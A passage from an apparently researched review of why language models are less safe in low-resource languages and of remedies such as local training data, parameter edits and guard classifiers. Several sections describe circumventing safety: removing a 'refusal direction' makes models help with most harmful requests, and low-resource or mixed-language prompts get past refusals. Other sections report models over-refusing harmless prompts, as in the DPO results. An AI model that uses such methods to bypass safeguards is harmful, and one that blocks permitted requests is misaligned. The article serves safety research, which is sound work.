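| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared because training helped the high-resource languages more, even though every language had the same examples. The reward model, which was meant to distinguish better answers from worse ones, was 63.3% accurate in high-resource languages and 49.4% accurate in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help either group.

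Shen and colleagues concluded that the problem probably starts in pretraining, where the model sees too little text in these languages to learn much from safety examples later. Their direct test of this is weak, though. They gave the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining didn't narrow the gap. The machine-translated safety examples were probably also worst in the smallest languages, which would make them less useful there.

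Lucas and colleagues use the reward model's chance-level accuracy to argue that safety training after pretraining can't work in low-resource languages. One model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained almost entirely on English, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also cite *The Language Barrier* for claims about GPT-5, although that paper was published before GPT-5 was released.

Safety training data in languages beyond the high-resource ones can help newer models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested a method that trains the parts of a model that handle safety across languages. On two models and two benchmarks, training only on high-resource languages consistently worked less well than training on other languages too. Scarce safety data is therefore part of the problem, but a model also has to know a language well enough to learn from it.

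### English training that did carry over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, got much better results by training on English alone. They gave models 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and trained them to prefer the non-toxic one. They tested the models in 17 languages with prompts designed to provoke toxic text. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations, and the researchers recorded how often at least one was toxic.

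| Model | Before training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers changed less than 2% of their parameters. The models' writing also became somewhat less fluent.

To find out why the training carried over, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons, which are small units within a layer. Each neuron responds to particular patterns by adding a fixed vector to the token's vector. Some of these added vectors made toxic words more likely in several languages at once, and toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons. English training made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too.

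Safety training carried over best to languages whose sentences the model could match with their English translations. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. An automatic toxicity scorer supports all 17 languages tested, so the results don't show how well the training would carry over to Igbo or Twi.

Avoiding toxic words probably also transfers more easily than refusing harmful requests. The model only has to make certain words less likely, whatever the user wants. To refuse a politely worded request for help with fraud, it has to work out what the request is for and then write a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found limited transfer of refusals, even from English to Chinese.

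### One signal for refusal

Yet refusals in different languages do seem to share a mechanism. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They ran them through several open models and calculated a "refusal direction":

r = average vector for harmful prompts − average vector for harmless prompts

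They could then remove this direction from every vector while the model was running:

new vector = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Here v is the original vector and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1. The dot product v · r̂ measures how far v points in that direction, and the formula removes that part of v.

Removing the English direction made the models help with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai did the same, usually raising the share of harmful requests that the models helped with to about 90% or more. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. In Yoruba, the least safe language in the study, it cut the share that Gemma 2 9B helped with from 58% to 28%. These interventions show that the direction affects whether models refuse.

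A model can use the same refusal direction across languages and still be much less safe in some of them. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt scores at least 5 along this direction, and a harmful request scores 8 in English but only 4 in Swahili. The model refuses the English request and answers the Swahili one. Removing the direction would stop refusals in English, and adding 2 to the Swahili score would make the model refuse that request as well.

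Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful prompts in languages other than English often fail to trigger a refusal because models separate them less clearly from harmless ones. Their measure of separation doesn't fully support this. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, but the model helped with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

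Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with three more low-resource languages. The table shows how often the model helped with harmful requests.

| Language | Normally | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% |
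| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The English refusal direction worked in all three languages, but adding it only about halved the harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from those two languages were much less useful. For example, removing the Bashkir direction left the model almost as safe in English as before. This is probably because the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so the Bashkir vectors contain little refusal to extract. The refusal signal may also be elsewhere in the model, since the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one in layers later than the one Ivanova used.

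Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has far more training text. Tajik is just as closely related to a larger language, Farsi, but is written in Cyrillic, while Farsi uses Arabic script. Perhaps safety carries over between related languages more easily when they share a script, but three languages and one model are far too few to tell.

### Does the model recognise the harm?

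Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether models detect harmful requests that they fail to refuse. They ran three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

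The researchers calculated a direction like the one above from ten high-resource languages, then scored prompts in the other languages along it. They used AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in English, much as in the Swahili example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount of it and the models still failed to refuse some requests.

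This supports the second explanation, that models detect harm without acting on it. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects, so a model could distinguish them from the harmful ones by alarming words alone.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, made the test harder by using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in the way that "How do I kill a computer process?" resembles a question about murder. They trained a classifier on Qwen 2.5 7B's vectors for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. These are some of the AUC scores:

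| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than chance when it could not rely on alarming words. Results for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main reason. When translated back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The classifier tended to do worse in languages that need more tokens per word, although it did well in Hindi, which needs about as many as Amharic.

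Both studies can be right. Aziz and colleagues used mostly blatant requests. If a model can pick these out in Swahili but still answers them, its recognition of harm is only weakly linked to refusal. With subtler requests, a model may not understand the language well enough to recognise the harm. Balani and Panda didn't measure refusals or change the models' vectors, so their results don't show how often poor recognition causes a harmful answer.

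Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less carry-over. They translated harmful questions into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, had native speakers correct them, and tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they calculated the difference between the average vectors of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how much of the English difference it contained:

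retained signal = (r_language · r_English) / (r_English · r_English)

A score of 100% would mean that the language has the full English signal, and 0% that it has none. A negative score means that harmful prompts point slightly away from refusal. These are the results for a middle layer:

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
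| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

The researchers also compared directions by cosine similarity, which ignores their length and is 1 when they match exactly. It was 0.46 for Swahili in Llama and below 0.15 in every other case in the table.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful meaning but don't connect it to refusal. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so it must have understood the request. But native speakers also judged that Mistral generally understood all four languages poorly, and poor comprehension would weaken the signal too. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational because they measured the vectors without changing them to see what happened. They add that the tokenizer may distort the results, especially in Amharic, and that larger models may behave differently.

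These tiny signals seem to contradict the high AUC scores that Aziz and colleagues found, since both studies included Swahili and Amharic. Part of the explanation is that AUC measures how consistently harmful prompts score above harmless ones, while the signal measures the size of the difference. If harmful prompts score 1.0 and harmless ones 0.9, with almost no variation within each group, the AUC is nearly perfect even though the difference is tiny compared with English. That can't explain the negative values, so the choice of prompts and layers presumably matters too.

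### Some requests, and some models, don't fit

If culturally specific wording caused most of the safety gap, the gap should be concentrated in particular requests. Zhang and colleagues looked for such requests by testing models from five companies in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. After they adjusted for the overall difficulty of each language, 44% of prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other languages. The most affected prompts were often about theft, property crime or weapons. Safety carried over better for prompts about more abstract harms, such as discrimination.

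Wording probably contributes to the gap, since native speakers found that some of the prompts sounded less threatening in translation, but it doesn't seem to explain most of it. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers adapt their translated prompts to local culture. The direction for the adapted prompts was almost identical to the direction for the literal translations, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, although this somewhat exaggerates the similarity because both directions start from the same harmless prompts. On TukaBench, the African benchmark, local content also made models less safe even in English. Unfamiliar content may therefore cause failures in every language without widening the gap much.

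Zhang and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and found that answers were less consistent in low-resource languages. A model might refuse a request in Javanese on six tries and help on four. We would expect this if harmful requests in these languages often score close to the model's threshold for refusing.

Their finding that some models are least safe in English fits the three-step argument least well. The GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English, but Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 model configurations were again least safe in English, though these now included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. Zhang and colleagues don't know why. One possible explanation is that helpfulness training also happens mostly in English. If a developer puts more effort into helpfulness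 than into refusals, the model may become most willing to help with harmful requests in English.

### When bad writing limits the harm

A model that writes poor Igbo may not be able to give much dangerous help in it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, using ten models and 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request came with a link to an English web page that would help with the task. The model could refuse to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. The table compares English requests with Igbo ones, and the last column is the product of the first two rates.

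| Model | Opened the page: English / Igbo | Then gave a harmful answer: English / Igbo | Did both: English / Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72% / 96% | 77% / 56% | 55% / 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% / 96% | 40% / 24% | 26% / 23% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% / 36% | 77% / 73% | 26% / 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% / 89% | 47% / 70% | 22% / 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% / 77% | 44% / 80% | 9% / 62% |

The rates are high partly because the page supplied the harmful information, so they are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The differences between models are more informative. The two smallest models opened the page more often in Igbo but were less likely to give a harmful answer afterwards, so their overall results hardly changed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more likely both to open the page and to give a harmful answer afterwards. Gemma 4 31B stayed about the same, which shows that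 a capable model doesn't have to be less safe in Igbo.

Most of the small models' harmless answers were not a sign of caution. When four of these models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of their harmless answers were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model claimed to have trouble with the language or wrote something unusable.

Writing better in a language can therefore make a model more dangerous if its safety training doesn't keep up. The study's four models with private parameters, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when they had to write in English, and 57.4% when they had to write in the language of a translated page. Most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi, which have much more text online than Igbo and Swahili, the other two languages compared. Harmful answers may also increase in Igbo and Hausa as developers train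 models on more text in those languages.

A model's poor writing in a language also does little to stop someone who looks for the language with the weakest safeguards. The model has to understand the request in that language but can answer in another, as one model often did with Telugu prompts in the test by government institutes.

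## What narrows the safety gap?

A developer who wants a model to behave as safely in Bengali as in English can retrain it on better examples, edit its parameters directly, or leave it unchanged and check its messages with another program. Researchers have reduced harmful answers with all three methods, which differ in cost and in how many harmless requests the model refuses. Few researchers have tried any of them on the smallest languages.

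### Translated examples or local ones?

The cheapest way to get safety training data in another language is to translate the English data. Shen and colleagues found that training on the translated data helped low-resource languages much less than high-resource ones, though poor translation may partly explain the difference.

The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a more careful attempt in Hindi. Ordinary translation software often corrupts code, formulas and web addresses, so the researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, translate the preference data and leave those parts unchanged. They then discarded poor translations. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. This method needs a lot of computing power but few people. The main objection is that it can only teach a model about harms covered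 in the original English data.

Filtering also matters when developers copy refusals from a stronger model. In another experiment in the review, training on all of a stronger model's refusals raised the success rate of jailbreaking attempts by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous ones reduced this effect.

The alternative is to ask local people which answers they prefer. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises a study that covered 11 cultures and subjects such as migration, religion and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators considered insensitive or harmful. Training on the annotators' preferences substantially reduced such answers, and the models often got better at answering the questions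 too. The summary gives no figures, so this result is hard to compare with the Hindi one.

Local preference data doesn't have to be very expensive. At RTP-LX's pay rates, 10,000 judgments would cost about $6,300 to $18,000 if each took two minutes. Writing new prompts and answers would cost more, and some languages may have too few qualified annotators.

The most direct comparisons between local and translated data come from guard classifiers. According to the review, the classifier CultureGuard did better outside English than models trained on translated English data. Its developers used language models to generate 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages, and native speakers checked them. LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, got worse when its developers added directly translated examples. Local content seems worth producing, though people may not have to write all of it.

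### Three training methods in Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, compared training methods on Singlish, an English-based creole with influences from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages that had no explicit safety training. They collected harmless and highly toxic comments from a Singapore forum and local Reddit pages and turned them into prompts. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the toxic prompts using a list of harmful Singlish terms, and the researchers kept SEA-Lion's own answers to the harmless ones. They trained each model on 25,000 examples.

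The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning on the good answers. The other two methods depend on how much more probable training has made an answer:

r = log(probability in the new model / probability in the original model)

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. It minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · [r(better answer) − r(worse answer)])

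σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers labelled good or bad. It tries to increase this value:

value of a good answer = σ(β · [r − z])

value of a bad answer = σ(β · [z − r])

Here z is a reference point based on how far the new model has moved from the original. KTO could use the harmless prompts, which had one answer each, but DPO couldn't because it needs pairs. The researchers tested the results on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts:

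| Training | Toxic answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on toxic prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

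DPO produced fewer toxic answers than fine-tuning, but its model also refused more than two-thirds of harmless prompts. The last row suggests that the training data was the main cause. Without harmless examples, KTO also led the model to refuse far too often, because a model that sees only toxic prompts can do well in training by refusing everything. Developers who can't collect preference pairs in a small language can still collect ordinary harmless questions, and including these in training seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and KTO.

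Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but their results don't support that figure. With fine-tuning followed by KTO, toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The same model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, so at least 8.3% of its answers were refusals that also scored as toxic. The automatic toxicity scorer may have marked some refusals as toxic because they repeated offensive words.

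The training did little harm to general ability. Average scores on a set of standard English tests fell by 2.9% with fine-tuning and KTO together, and rose by 2.1% with KTO alone. However, Singlish is an easy case because a model trained mostly on English can already understand much of it, which isn't true of Khmer or Igbo. The safety test measured toxic comments, and it is probably easier to stop a model from making those than from helping with harmful requests.

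### Editing 3% of the parameters

A developer may not need to retrain a model if they can find and edit the few parameters that matter. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tried this with attention heads. They chose the heads separately for each language, using five simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If this made the right answer more probable, they judged the head important for tasks in that language.

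The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer harmful questions. The difference between the two models gave them a "harm vector", which they subtracted from the original:

harm vector = parameters of the harmful copy − parameters of the original

new parameters = original parameters − λ · harm vector

They applied the subtraction only to the selected heads, about 3% of all parameters, and λ sets how large the change is. They tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters in twelve languages, ranging from English and Chinese to Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. Their own benchmark had 3,000 prompts, with 25 for each of ten types of harm in every language. They report large reductions in harmful answers in high-, medium- and low-resource languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* adds that scores on general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions, held up. (It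 gives the number of languages as ten and the number of prompts as 3,150, which are the figures for MultiJail.)

Banerjee and colleagues describe the selected heads as the ones most responsible for harmful content, but they chose the heads by their effect on tasks such as naming capital cities. The experiment therefore shows only that changing a small part of the model can be enough to narrow the safety gap, not that these heads have a special connection to harm.

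The method needs no examples of refusals in the target language. However, the developer has to repeat the search for every language and create a deliberately harmful model, which could do damage if it leaked. The main objection is that MMLU has few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model could keep its score and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

Some other methods also change only part of the model's internal processing. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that training the connections involved in safety across languages produced fewer harmful answers on average than ordinary fine-tuning, DPO or KTO, with the largest gains outside high-resource languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* describes a fix for prompts that mix languages, such as Hindi and English. In one study, mixing languages raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 9% to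 about 69%, apparently because it reduced the model's attention to words such as "violence". Restoring that attention recovered about 80% of the lost safety, which would still leave about 21% of harmful requests successful.

### Adding a guard classifier

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a guard classifier to check its inputs and outputs. To make one, researchers label messages in many languages as harmful or harmless and fine-tune a model to predict the labels. The service then blocks whatever the classifier flags as harmful. This works even for organisations that use a company's model through an API and can't retrain it.

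The review reports large gains over classifiers built mainly for English. SEALGuard, which covers nine languages used in Southeast Asia, stopped harmful prompts at a rate 48% higher than Meta's Llama Guard. ConsistentGuard beat larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 examples. The review doesn't report how often either one blocks harmless messages.

Lucas and colleagues tested 20 guard classifiers on Standard American English and 50 other English dialects. Before any extra training, average accuracy was 82.8% on the standard variety and 67.1% on the others. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt reduced the gap to 1.8 percentage points, but mainly by lowering accuracy on standard English to 67.7%. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and reduced the average gap to at most 0.2 points, though the rate of missed harmful messages was still 5.6 to 6.4 points higher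 in six dialects.

Fine-tuning removed almost all of a 15.7-point gap. Lucas and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that later training can't fully make up for what is missing from pretraining, but the result supports collecting examples in neglected dialects at least as strongly. Igbo would be a harder test because most classifiers have been trained on so little of it.

Guard classifiers can need fairly little compute. In the same study, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored within 1.1 points of its 8-billion-parameter teacher model. The main weakness of guard classifiers is that they don't make the underlying model safer. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier.

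### Translating a message before checking it

If a good classifier exists only in English, a service can translate each message into English first. This requires no new safety data, and *Translate, then Detect* found that it usually worked better than running existing classifiers on the original message. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports that translation and extra processing in English also helped small models refuse harmful requests, but made little difference to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, presumably because it could already handle the original language well enough.

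Translation can lose exactly the information that a check needs. The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) gives an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman says that her water has broken, using an expression that translates word for word as "thrown away water". Suppose she sends it to a health service that translates messages before checking them:

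| Step | Word-for-word translation | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| English text | I have thrown away water | My water has broken |
| Is it harmful? | No | No |
| Is it urgent? | No | Yes, labour may be starting |
| Likely result | Routine answer about water | Referral to a nurse |

The word-for-word translation gets each word right but loses the meaning of the expression, and the English classifier can't recover it because it receives only the translation. A test that checked only for harmful messages would also miss the mistake, since "harmless" is the right answer in both columns. The opposite error is also possible. In English, "break a leg" wishes an actor luck, but a literal translation into another language could look like a threat, and a filter might block it.

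A better translator would fix both examples but would still have trouble with new slang and local insults. The review describes one partial solution, a method designed to preserve toxic meaning when translating Singlish.

Lucas and colleagues also object that translation adds delay and expense, that an attacker could try to exploit the translation step, and that translating makes English the standard by which a service judges every other language. These are good reasons to prefer a classifier that works on the original text when a reliable one exists. Many languages have no such classifier, and for them an imperfect check in English is probably better than no check.

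### What safety training costs in helpfulness

A model can become safer in a language by becoming less useful in it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model with a version from which they had removed the refusal direction. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts per language that resembled harmful ones. The languages were English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5 mini then chose the more helpful answer to each prompt. The researchers calculated:

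safety cost = share of prompts on which the version without refusals was more helpful

extra cost = safety cost in the language − safety cost in English

If, for example, the version without refusals won on 40% of prompts in English and 50% in Korean, the loss of helpfulness would be ten points larger in Korean. In most cases, the loss was larger outside English. Safety training often improved safety less in those languages too, so their speakers got a model that was both less helpful and less safe. In Chinese, safety improved about as much as in English, but helpfulness usually fell more. Qwen3 32B lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there.

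Refusals explained most of the loss on the set of prompts closest to being harmful. On the other two sets, both versions refused about equally often, but the safety-trained model's answers tended to be less complete and less practical, which counting only refusals would not detect.

GPT-4o translated the prompts, and some may sound more dangerous in translation, which could explain part of the difference. Still, making a model more cautious in Korean to close the safety gap may lead it to refuse more harmless prompts from Korean speakers. The Singlish experiment suggests that this can be avoided, since the model refused only 1% of harmless prompts after both fine-tuning and KTO.

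### Few remedies reach the smallest languages

The review of 50 studies focuses on African and other low-resource languages, but most of the remedies it describes come from work on Asian languages and Singlish. Soteria's low-resource group was Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, which all have far more text online than Igbo or Twi. One promising method copies the layers that matter most for safety from one model into another that knows the target language better, with no further training. Its developers tested it on MultiJail, where the lowest-resource languages are Swahili and Javanese. For West African languages such as Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, the review lists a new test of refusals, which can measure a model's safety but not improve it.

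It concludes that researchers have hardly validated these remedies on African languages, and that the gains will stay small as long as pretraining data contains so little of those languages. The second claim may be too pessimistic, since Wang and colleagues cut Gemma 2's harmful answers in Yoruba by about half by adding the English refusal direction. But they ran that experiment to explain how refusals work, and a developer would also need to know how many harmless Yoruba requests the change would block.

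Fine-tuning a model on new languages can also make it less safe, even when all the training data is harmless, as happened in one experiment the review cites. A team that adapts an open model to Hausa, for example, should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, and perhaps its safety training.

Lucas and colleagues want developers to put safety material into pretraining. They point to safety context distillation, in which a model learns from the safe answers a model gives when given safety instructions, and cite reductions in harm of 78–89% across languages. However, those figures come from the Aya project, which used the method during fine-tuning, so they are better evidence that later training can work.

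### Will better models close the gap anyway?

Some people might reasonably expect the safety gap to close on its own, because models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. Safety in other languages may arrive a little later than ability. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that gained little from translation fits this view. So does GPT-5.2, whose rate of harmful answers was only a few points higher in African languages than in English. In 2024, Shen and colleagues found a much larger gap for GPT-4.

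The two tests used different prompts and definitions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Newer models have also had more safety training, and nobody has separated its effect from that of general ability.

Lucas and colleagues reject this view for three reasons. Developers measure safety mostly in English, so they may overestimate how far progress has spread. Larger models learn most from whatever text is plentiful, which could widen the gap. Reward models of any size do no better than chance in low-resource languages. The third claim is the weakest, because it relies heavily on Shen and colleagues' experiment with one small model, and Lucas and colleagues say the key figures need independent replication.

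Greater ability may not narrow the safety gap, because it can also make a model more dangerous. When Nawal and colleagues gave models a web page that would help with a harmful request, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to give harmful help in Igbo than in English. Two much smaller models were about as likely to do so in Igbo as in English. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes caused by poor comprehension, but developers will still have to train them to refuse harmful requests in the languages they learn.

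### Who decides, and who has to deliver?

Lucas and colleagues argue that the people affected should help decide which answers count as harmful, a question that technical methods don't settle. They would apply the same rules everywhere to harms such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons, and let communities define local harms, such as caste-based slurs. Local speakers can also identify euphemisms that English-trained filters miss and harmless subjects that models refuse to discuss. When researchers worked with children and teachers in Nigeria, for instance, concerns about electricity and farming came up.

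Communities would also be able to allow research on their data but forbid commercial use, ask for a share of the benefits, or refuse altogether. Lucas and colleagues model this on Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

This is a plausible way to find harms that an English-speaking team would overlook, but Lucas and colleagues don't compare it experimentally with ordinary safety training. The training on local annotators' preferences is the closest evidence. People within a community also disagree, and a majority might classify a minority's legitimate speech as harmful. Lucas and colleagues propose measuring how often models refuse legitimate requests, but they would define "legitimate" by the community's own policy, so the measure wouldn't reveal whether that policy was unfair.

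In February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. According to the text quoted in Mint's *AI Summit*, the signatories "aspire to improve AI performance and high-quality experiences for users across the globe".

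The more concrete part of the language pledge is about testing. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, the companies will evaluate their systems in some languages and cultural contexts, but can choose the tools, the benchmarks and which systems to prioritise. They will also work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. The reported wording sets no minimum level of safety, and a company could keep the promise without testing safety at all, for example by testing how well a model summarises Hindi news.

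The signatories also promised to publish statistics on how people use AI by the next summit, in Switzerland. News reports mention no deadline for the language tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was a good sign to have any commitments at all (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the language pledge but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to run some of the tests, local experts to help design them, and companies to publish detailed results.

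There is little sign so far that the companies have kept their New Delhi commitments. The Frontier Model Forum's July brief cites the commitments and gives developers sensible advice, but it contains no new test results. Companies may have run tests privately, or published results without mentioning the commitments. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages could count towards them, but the tests included no African language and Anthropic published no separate scores.

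In September 2026 the Gates Foundation brought together a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in under-represented languages. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* calls for collecting data with consent, sharing it openly where possible, and making sure developers use common benchmarks. A secretariat will track each member's commitments, though the Associated Press reports that the partners are still working out how to govern the coalition. The coalition mainly aims to make models more useful, and Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". The new data could also support safety training in those languages, but only if developers choose to use it that way.
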